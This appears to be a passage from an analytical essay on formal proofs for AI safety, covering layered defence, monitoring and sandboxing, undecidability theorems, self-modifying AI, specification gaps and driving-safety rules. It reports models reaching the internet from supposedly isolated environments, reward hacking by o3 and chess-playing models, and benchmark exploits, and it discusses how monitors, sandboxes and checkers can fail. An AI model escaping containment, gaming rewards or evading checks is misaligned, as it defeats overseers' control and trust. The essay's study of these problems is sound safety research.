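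A partial proof has the same weakness. An adversary who finds every flaw will also find the fifth of the routes that the proof doesn't cover, and at the rates in the table is almost certain to succeed within a thousand attempts. If such an adversary can defeat three imperfect layers, it can also defeat two imperfect layers and an incomplete proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the proofs must cover everything, but Omohundro accepts that the world is a long way from that. Until then, assuming such an adversary gives us a reason to use proof alongside the other layers, but no reason to prefer it to them.

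The proof does have one advantage over a filter with a 10% miss rate, which is that engineers can read what it covers and so know where to put the other layers. If they add a third ordinary layer on the uncovered routes alone, an attacker who picks one of those routes gets through 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and random attacks succeed 0.02% of the time. Fonseca and colleagues took this approach when they built tests for the unverified code around three proofs. It works less well when nobody has noticed what the proof leaves out, as happened with the Wi-Fi handshake.

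### Layered defence at OpenAI and in the official report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists mathematical proof among the tools for developing safer models, but gives it a small role. Such proofs assume that a model will be used in the same conditions it was tested in. They do not yet scale to large models, researchers have not tried them against many types of adversary, and developers have made little use of them in production. Experts disagree considerably about how promising they are. These objections mostly concern proofs about the AI model itself, and apply less to proofs about the sandbox or the access check, which are ordinary software.

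AI companies' published safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that the aviation and nuclear industries set. So even a developer who knew that 0.1% of attacks got through would have no agreed limit to compare that rate with.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which one safety layer caught what an earlier one had missed. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access.

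In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another, and did not list formal proof among them. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and if they cannot establish within another 30 that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A proof about the sandbox would use no computing power while the system runs, although engineers would have to repair it whenever they changed the code.

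In several incidents in 2026, AI models reached the internet from test or training environments that their developers had wrongly assumed were isolated. Some of these environments were misconfigured, and a proof that the isolation software works would not have prevented that if it assumed correct setup. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a September case, OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the record of a more serious July incident through its new monitors and found that they would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the worst of the damage. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI had built the new monitors after studying the July incident.

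OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

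OpenAI's initial guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include repeated attacks on the company's own sandboxes, records that nobody can alter, and a system that can pause a training run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but was not sure they would be enough.

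A formal proof fits naturally into a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that a model in training cannot reach the internet. A theorem could support the part of this claim that concerns the isolation software. The developer would still need evidence that staff have configured the software as the theorem assumes, that the hardware behaves as described, and that no other connection exists. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof only moves the problem to its assumptions. In a safety case, someone at least has to list those assumptions and justify each one.

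By November OpenAI had changed how much it relied on each layer at different stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out of them. It also concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models.

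## Whether theorems of logic settle the question

Layered defence treats proof as one useful safeguard among several. Some researchers think theorems of logic settle whether proof can be more than that, but they disagree about the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue that any system without a safety proof has a flaw that an adversary could find. Later papers cite theorems by Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice to argue that nobody can prove a truly general AI safe.

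### If there is no proof, is there a flaw?

Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard language for stating axioms, in 1929. He showed that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement has no proof, it is false in some structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has only a finite number of states, and they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, "there must be a way to violate it".

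The finite number of states is essential. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some programs with unlimited memory never do anything forbidden, however long they run, but cannot be proved safe in this sense from the usual axioms of arithmetic. For each such program, the completeness theorem then gives a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the program does something forbidden, but only at a step whose number is larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. No real run reaches that step, so the lack of a proof does not reveal a flaw in the program.

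A safety property cannot be true but unprovable if the system has finitely many states and the description fixes exactly how each one leads to the next. Anyone with enough time could list every state the system can reach. If the list contains a forbidden state, the property is false; otherwise, the list proves the property. So Tegmark and Omohundro are right about the formal description, and they do not need Gödel's theorem to show it.

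A conclusion proved about the model may not hold for the device. The tank with the faulty sensor overheated despite the proof. A device can also be safe when no proof of its safety exists. If the controller switches the heater on at 49 degrees, the world model permits a rise to 51, so safety cannot be proved. But if the real heater is weak and never adds more than 1 degree, the water never exceeds 50. Tegmark and Omohundro list part of this problem among their open challenges, noting that any description of a physical system as a computation is an approximation whose error someone has to bound.

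A flaw can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan, a chip might accept only programs with a valid digital signature. If a signature is a string of 512 bits, for example, some string of that length would pass the check for a forbidden program. An attacker could guess that string by luck, so the statement "this chip never runs a forbidden program" is false in the formal description. Cryptographers instead prove a weaker theorem, that forging a signature is at least as hard as some problem they believe nobody can solve in practice. If a flaw of this kind is acceptable, the existence of a flaw does not show that an adversary will exploit it.

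### A proof too long to find

A device with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to check them all. A proof that the device is safe by listing every state exists mathematically, but it is too long for anyone to write down.

There is often a much shorter proof than checking every state. If a 300-bit counter starts at zero and adds 2 at every step, it never shows an odd number, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. This proof relies on a simple pattern, and a device that scrambles its bits at every step like a cipher may not have one. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast for every finite system. Even successful proofs can be enormous. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cites a computer proof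 that takes up 200 terabytes.

A developer who has searched for a proof for a year without finding one does not know whether the system has a flaw or the proof is just hard to find.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D halts and halting if H predicts that D loops forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

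Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. His result doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever sends a missile's launch code. To find out whether a program P halts on a certain input, someone could write a new program that runs P on that input, with P cut off from the outside, and then sends the launch code. The new program sends the code exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

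Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". Compilers already work this way. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that compilers use type systems to restrict how people can write programs, which makes certain properties decidable but reduces flexibility somewhat.

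A gatekeeper can refuse every program that comes without a proof, but it will then refuse some safe programs too. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit in its title. If a gatekeeper's rules certified every safe program and no unsafe one, anyone could check a program by running it step by step while searching through all possible certificates. An unsafe program would eventually send the launch code, and the search would eventually find a certificate for a safe one. This procedure would always finish and correctly determine whether the program is safe, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

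### The 2021 argument about containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. Their superintelligence is a machine whose program R takes the state of the world, D, as input and then acts on the world. It is general, meaning it can simulate any program on any input. People can contain it if they have a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise.

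Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof is the same as the one for the launch code, with a command called HarmHumans replacing the code. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result applies only to arbitrary programs.

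Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes the HarmHumans command. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. If a machine runs whatever program its input contains, including HarmHumans, then no algorithm can predict its behaviour for every input. But a machine that can run any program does not necessarily run every program it receives.

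The proof also applies only when the people in control must allow or forbid the whole run in advance. A gatekeeper could instead let the program run and block HarmHumans if the program ever reached it, without having to know beforehand whether it would. Harmful actions in the real world are not so clearly labelled, so the gatekeeper would need a good specification and world model to recognise them.

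Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way, because its developers would use a programming language that can express any computation. But seL4's developers used such a language, C, and still proved their operating system kernel correct.

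They also concede that people might judge whether a machine is harmful with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. Most supporters of guaranteed safe AI would be very happy with such an error rate. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims far more than the theorem shows.

### Systems designed for verification

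The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021. It compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, even though particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. Engineers need to verify only the system they are building, and they could design it to make this easier, for example by building an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

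This reply refutes the claim that verification is impossible in principle. CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, but tiny programs that nobody designed to be difficult can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines (very simple models of a computer) with five internal states. One of these machines halts after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled which five-state machines halt, with a proof that Rocq checked. For at least one six-state machine, whether it halts depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz conjecture.

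Most useful programs are easier to verify because, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, good programmers have an argument for why their code is correct, and a formal proof can follow that argument. The developers of a neural network usually have no such argument, because the network came from training. CSER accepts that complex programs may remain hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

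*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design AI systems so that they can be verified. Developers begin with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. Developers can then add a filter that checks each output against a standard and replaces any that fails with a harmless default, so that every final output meets the standard, whatever the network computes.

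Melo and colleagues warn that a loop can remove the guarantee, because an AI agent may run a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished, which might never happen. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. The limit makes other properties decidable in principle, but it doesn't make them true or quick to check. The agent could also do harm before reaching the limit, perhaps through a series of outputs that each pass the filter.

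### Why a truthful system must leave a question unanswered

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and general at once, using unusual definitions of all three words. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is general if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

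In the simplest version, the system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G's own code to find out whether G halts:

1. If A answers that G halts, G loops forever.
2. If A gives any other answer, G halts at once.

If the system A is safe, it cannot answer that the program G halts, because giving that answer would make it false. A must therefore give some other answer, and so G halts. A person who trusts A can follow this short proof, but A can never give the correct answer, so A is not general.

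The proof assumes that A is safe, and a person who trusts A can make that assumption. A could make the same assumption and reach the same conclusion, but giving its answer would make the answer false. The same construction works on people. If a program asks Alice whether it will halt, and loops forever if she says yes, everyone except Alice can correctly predict what it will do. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

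Training a new version of A to handle G does not avoid the result, because Panigrahy and Sharan can construct a new G for that version. Time limits do not help much either. For any limit of T steps, a short argument proves that some program will not halt within T steps, but a safe, trusted system needs nearly T steps to find this out. The problem remains even if the system gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25.

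But the theorem has little to do with the dangers that worry Tegmark and Omohundro. An AI does no harm by staying silent about G, and it could answer every question truthfully and still explain how to make a virus.

### An AI that rewrites itself

An AI may also change after verification. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI will remain safe as it modifies itself. He defines a safety property as any set of permitted input-output behaviours that some programs satisfy and others do not, and a general AI as one that can perform any computation and rewrite itself without restriction.

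He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for some rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof relies mainly on the fact that preserving this status is itself a property of what the program does, so Rice's theorem applies. He also counts a program that never produces output as unsafe, which is odd, since an AI that does nothing is usually harmless.

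Gumbau Mezquita concludes in the summer 2026 version of his paper, which he has since revised, that even if people know an AI is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This does not follow, because the theorem also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes its output for every input except zero. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right for every program known to be safe now.

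A different example supports his conclusion better. Suppose an AI can write any program and then replace itself with that program. Even if the current version only prints text, anyone checking whether the next version is safe would have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

Developers can avoid this by letting the AI install a new version only if a checker outside its control accepts a proof that the version meets the specification. Since the first version is safe and every later version has a valid proof, all of them are safe, by the same kind of induction as for the tank, however many times the AI changes. The checker only has to check the proof it receives, not work out whether an arbitrary program is safe.

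Gumbau Mezquita objects that under this option the AI would have to wait for each check and would lose safe upgrades whose proofs are too complex. These drawbacks could be large, but they do not make lasting guarantees impossible. He also argues that only another general AI can supervise a general AI, so every supervisor needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out the AI's behaviour unaided, but a 300-line proof checker does not need to be as capable as the AI that wrote the proof.

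The checker has to stay out of the AI's reach for a logical reason as well as a practical one. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI replacing the checker with one of equal strength could not use the old checker's axioms to prove that the new one is reliable. Yampolskiy describes the general problem as an endless series of verifiers, each needing another to verify it. In practice, people eventually have to trust a checker for reasons other than proof, such as its short code and a long record of surviving attacks.

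No theorem establishes how much a general AI could achieve under these restrictions. The restrictions would limit it little if it could prove most of its useful upgrades safe. If it could prove almost none of them safe, developers would be tempted to drop the requirement for proof.

Theorems of logic show that any true safety property of a finite, exactly described system has a proof, though perhaps one that nobody can find. They also show that a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs must refuse some safe ones if it never accepts an unsafe one. They do not show that an AI without a safety proof will fail, as Tegmark and Omohundro fear, or that a carefully designed AI cannot have such a proof. All these theorems apply only once somebody has stated exactly what "safe" means.

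## Whether safety can be written as a specification

A specification can easily omit a necessary requirement, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers. If an engineer requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets the specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

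A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order and to contain the same numbers as the input. If "the same numbers" means only that every number in one list appears in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the engineer has to require that each number appears equally often in both. Some proofs of correctness cover only runs that finish, so a program that runs forever would pass. If the list contains customer records sorted by age, the engineer may also need to specify which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

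The engineer can reasonably stop there, because almost everything that matters about sorting is in the two lists. For more open tasks, much of what matters is outside the program. A heater's specification has to mention the water, and a car's has to mention the road and the other drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

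Engineers can avoid writing a full specification by checking a few properties, but they can still leave out one that matters. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds explains that his testing library, Hypothesis, lets people write something closer to an ordinary test instead of a specification. If someone tests a sorting function only for ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass however many inputs the library tries, though a person who looked at the output would notice the problem immediately.

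### Logging in with a stolen password

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise list a machine with this property among the "low-hanging fruit". One version of the specification requires somebody to enter a valid credential for an account before a session opens on it.

The requirement that nobody can get into a computer without a valid credential is short and precise, and a proof that a system meets it would be valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro mention security flaws in ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, and in bash, which runs typed commands. If the proof covered every route into the machine, it would rule out flaws that let attackers in without a credential.

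But their stated purpose was to stop malicious outsiders from stealing or exploiting powerful AI systems. Attackers could still do that in several ways without violating the specification:

- An attacker sends an engineer to a fake login page, records her password and uses it on the real one.
- An attacker phones the help desk, pretends to be the engineer and asks for a new password.
- An outsider pays an employee who has legitimate access to copy the AI model.

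In each case the computer can check that the credential is valid, but not whether the person using it should have access.

The company can add requirements, such as a physical key as well as a password for login. This would defeat the fake page if the key works only with the real site. But people lose keys, so the company needs a way to replace them, and an attacker can then try to deceive whoever issues the replacements. Tegmark and Omohundro mention password resets, but as part of a separate problem, the protection of private communications. Against insiders, the company could require two employees to approve any copying of the model. This rule is also easy to specify, and it stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate.

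The claim is correct for a narrow property, but wrong if it means that specifying who should have access is easy. The proof would still be an improvement, because attackers would have to deceive or bribe someone instead of exploiting a software flaw.

### Damage to other people's systems

The login requirement concerns only one computer. Specifying that a program will not damage anything else is much harder. A reader of Dickson's essay gave the example of an old database server with an unknown bug.

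Engineers prove that the program itself is secure by showing that it keeps its required properties whatever input it receives. They have its code and know what it is supposed to do. The reader thought foreseeable techniques could produce such proofs, even for a program's complete behaviour.

To prove that the program threatens nothing else, engineers would have to account for every system it can reach. They do not have the code of most of those systems, and may not know what each is supposed to do. They could instead prove that the program never affects anything outside itself, but then it couldn't do much useful work. The reader added that software is the easier case, because people can reproduce a database's behaviour exactly, including its bugs, but cannot do the same for a human body.

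The database's owner could instead prove that the database works correctly whatever requests arrive, so that nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send them. This is roughly Omohundro's plan for infrastructure, and it makes good sense for systems that people can rebuild. But old databases remain exposed until somebody replaces them, and nobody can redesign the human immune system to make it easier to verify.

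### The safe distance between two cars

Driving is a useful intermediate case because the physics is simple but other people are involved. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, has written a formal specification for driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Amnon Shashua, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shaked Shammah first described it in an academic paper, according to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*.

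They began with the ordinary idea that if someone hits your car from behind, it is not your fault. The driver behind must therefore leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the required gap in metres is:

d = rt + ½at² + (r + at)² / (2b) − f² / (2B)

- r and f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- t is the time the rear car takes to respond.
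- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will then brake.
- B is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres before braking and reaches 32 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32² / 8 = 128 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16, or about 56 metres. The required gap is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to about 85 metres and the required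 gap to about 60.

Someone has to choose between 4 and 6, and the three researchers wanted regulators to set these numbers, perhaps with different values for human drivers, automated cars, and wet or snowy roads. They said some of the limits describe what people can reasonably expect of other drivers, not what a car can physically do.

A developer could prove that a car complies with either version of the rule, but mathematics cannot settle the trade-off between road capacity and safety. If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour with the larger gap and about 1,660 with the smaller. But if regulators assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², that car could keep a 60-metre gap and still hit the stopped car ahead at more than 18 m/s.

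A car can also comply with the right version of RSS and still crash. Suppose the front driver sees a child and brakes at 10 m/s², when the RSS limit is 8. A car 103 metres behind could respond exactly as RSS requires and still hit the front car at about 9 m/s. Under RSS, the front driver would be responsible because she braked harder than the limit. The theorem rules out collisions only when both cars respond properly.

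Mobileye claims that a self-driving car that applies the model "will never cause an accident". This claim depends on accepting the specification's definition of responsibility, and on the car measuring speeds and distances correctly. The company also expects such cars to be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human drivers. Both claims are about blame, but passengers want to avoid crashes whoever is responsible.

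The specification also had to grow to cover ordinary traffic. If a parked car suddenly reverses into the car behind it, the driver behind is not at fault, so the researchers added a second definition for cars moving in opposite directions. They needed ten definitions before they reached junctions. Unless the specification includes right of way, a car on a main road might have to slow down at a junction for every car approaching on a side road with a stop sign. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* describes a further duty to swerve into the next lane when something suddenly appears ahead, if this would not cause another collision, even when it breaks a rule about lane markings.

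RSS is still a strong example of what people can specify, because engineers can calculate with it and critics can object to a particular number. It also supports Dalrymple and colleagues' point about whole systems, that people can specify safe distances for a car even when they cannot formally specify what its cameras should recognise as a pedestrian.

### From no specification to everything people want

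Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies their scale to a self-driving car.

| Level | Kind of specification | What it might mean for a car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer just trains the car to drive |
| 1 | A group of people judge safety by intuition | A panel watches test drives |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI nobody can inspect | "Drive safely" |
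| 3 | Formal rules written by hand for limited properties | A safe distance from the car in front |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | "Never hit a pedestrian", where a network decides what a pedestrian is |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, each audited by people | A large rulebook for traffic, checked rule by rule |
| 6 | Formal rules written by hand for comprehensive safety | A complete account of safe driving |
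| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | All of the above, and every other human concern |

Most specifications in existing verified systems are at level 3. Moving up the scale narrows the specification gap but can introduce other problems. At level 4, for example, a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian covers only the people the network recognises as pedestrians. Level 5 depends on AI that can write good specifications.

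Developers could also try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different goals. A driver who always slows down outside a school may care about the children or about the speed camera. If the AI wrongly concludes that the driver cares about the camera, it may slow down only at schools that have one.

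### What happens to the things a goal omits

An omission from a specification does more damage when a capable system optimizes for what the specification includes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose a delivery company divides 10 units of money between speed and brake maintenance, and the real value of the service is the product of the two amounts. The company spends 2 on speed and 8 on brakes, for a value of 16. It then tells an AI to increase speed and doesn't mention brakes. The value rises to 25 when the AI reaches an even split, but falls to 9 when it spends 9 on speed and 1 on brakes, and to zero when it spends everything on speed. Speed improves at every step, so the AI's measure doesn't show the decline in value.

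*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general model of this problem, in which resources are limited and a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. The paper gives the exact conditions under which pursuing any such goal indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also studies two remedies, letting the goal refer to the full state of the world and letting the person update the goal over time. At the delivery company, the owner could inspect the vans when the split reached 6 and 4 and change the instructions, but this works only if the damage becomes visible before it is irreversible.

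Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to go further. "Spend at least 5 on brakes" meets this condition, while "make the vans as safe as possible" does not. But the AI may still be trying to maximise speed within the rules, and if no rule protects the drivers' sleep, it can gain speed by giving them longer shifts.

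A goal can also fail because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that mistakenly give an AI credit for a means to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the AI must then wait 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If the written reward also gives 5 points for each step the AI spends at a halfway stage, its best strategy is to stay there forever. The paper proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment.

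These results are about idealised agents that find the best strategy for their goal. Real models are less thorough, so experiments are needed to find out how often they exploit a badly written task.

### Full marks for an unsolved task

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the AI exploits the way people measure success. The paper cites reports from 2025 in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model. Palisade Research reported similar behaviour when o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 played chess.

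Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used AI agents to look for flaws in ten popular benchmarks that test how well such agents handle programming, web browsing and other computer tasks. They found 219 flaws, and exploiting them earned nearly perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Because the agents were deliberately looking for exploits, these results show how weak the scoring was, not how often models cheat during ordinary work.

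*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures this more directly, using 21 text games with deliberately planted flaws so that software can detect when a model exploits one. Exploitation rates varied widely between models and between types of flaw. A model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, so a developer cannot assume that a model which behaved honestly in one set of tests will do so elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 realistic coding environments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings, five of them outside programming.

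Benchmarks are not formal specifications. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents large tasks, from data-format readers to operating-system kernels, along with a set of visible tests. The researchers then use hidden tests to measure whether the program does what they wanted. For example, an agent asked to write a program that sorts lists could pass three visible tests by storing their answers. Hidden tests would expose this, and so would formal verification, because the proof has to cover every list.

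But the agent could also write a program that always returns an empty list. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, this program provably satisfies it. Hidden tests would catch the problem if their author had thought to check that the output contains the same items as the input. Formal verification prevents a common form of gaming, in which a program works only on the examples that somebody checks, but it doesn't prevent a program from violating a requirement that nobody wrote down.

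### Ways to narrow the gap

Nora Ammann mainly argues that developers often don't need to define harm. They can specify which states a system may enter in a particular setting, then require it to reach a goal without entering any others. For example, a tank must stay at or below 50 degrees, or a car must keep the required gap. In her backup-controller design, the permitted states are the recoverable ones.

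Omohundro gives a similar answer about machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. He says he never meant the machine to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. The list is a good specification because a computer can check whether a sequence is on it. The board could still approve something dangerous by mistake, and researchers would have to wait for permission to make harmless new sequences, but regulators are familiar with both problems.

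A safety specification works well when people can list the permitted actions or measure the forbidden states. It does not help much with persuasion. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. A list of approved sentences would be safe but would make a chatbot nearly useless, and no one can define every manipulative conversation in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the cautious requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That is also hard to reconcile with giving advice, since people ask for advice to act on it.

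Ammann also favors formal specifications because people can read and audit them. Some developers instead train a language model on a written "constitution" of principles, and it is not always clear how those principles affect what the model does. With RSS, a cyclists' group could object that the assumed response time is too short, and everyone would know which number was in dispute. Being able to read a specification helps people settle disagreements about acceptable risk, but it is a less reliable way to find omissions, because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. People could read IronFleet's specification, and it still allowed a request to take effect twice.

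Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate versions disagree. Given "ascending order" and "ascending order with the same items", an AI could point out that returning an empty list for a non-empty input satisfies only the first. The engineer would immediately see which version she wanted. Wang and colleagues have built a similar system, tested on benchmarks, that finds flaws in specifications and repairs them over several rounds.

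This search is probably the most useful of the replies, because it turns an omission in the specification into an example people can inspect. But a person still has to recognise the example as bad, which is easy when a program satisfies the specification by doing nothing and much harder when a plan for a power grid has a harmful side effect ten years later. The search is also a form of testing, so flaws may remain after it stops finding them, and a more capable AI might find them later.

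Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety share this difficulty. A company that trains a model on human ratings also relies on an imperfect measure of what people want, usually one it can't state as clearly as a formal specification. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the specification gap as a special weakness of proof, but it doesn't support Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only proof is enough. Some safeguards can respond to a harm that nobody described in advance. A person monitoring an AI, for example, can stop it because something looks wrong, whereas a gatekeeper lets through anything that meets the specification.

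## Whether a model can stand in for the world

Even with a perfect specification, a gatekeeper will let a harmful action through if its world model wrongly predicts that the action is safe. A guarantee is therefore only as good as the match between the model and the world. A few measurements can establish that match for a water tank, but sceptics doubt that anyone can establish it for a virus, a city street or a conversation.

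### What physicists know about everyday matter

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to work from. Omohundro replied, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, that people already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics.

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know the theory underlying everyday events. He calls it the Core Theory, and it combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak. Experiments have tested it at all the energies that matter in everyday life. A theory of this type specifies the range in which it should hold. Newton's law of gravity came with no such range, so only observation could show that it fails when gravity is strong.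 Physicists will probably discover new particles, but Carroll argues that these would be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday events.

A reader of Omohundro's reply objected that this knowledge is of little use to engineers. He said that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors. They take many of their numbers from measurements, and they overbuild to suppress effects their approximations leave out.

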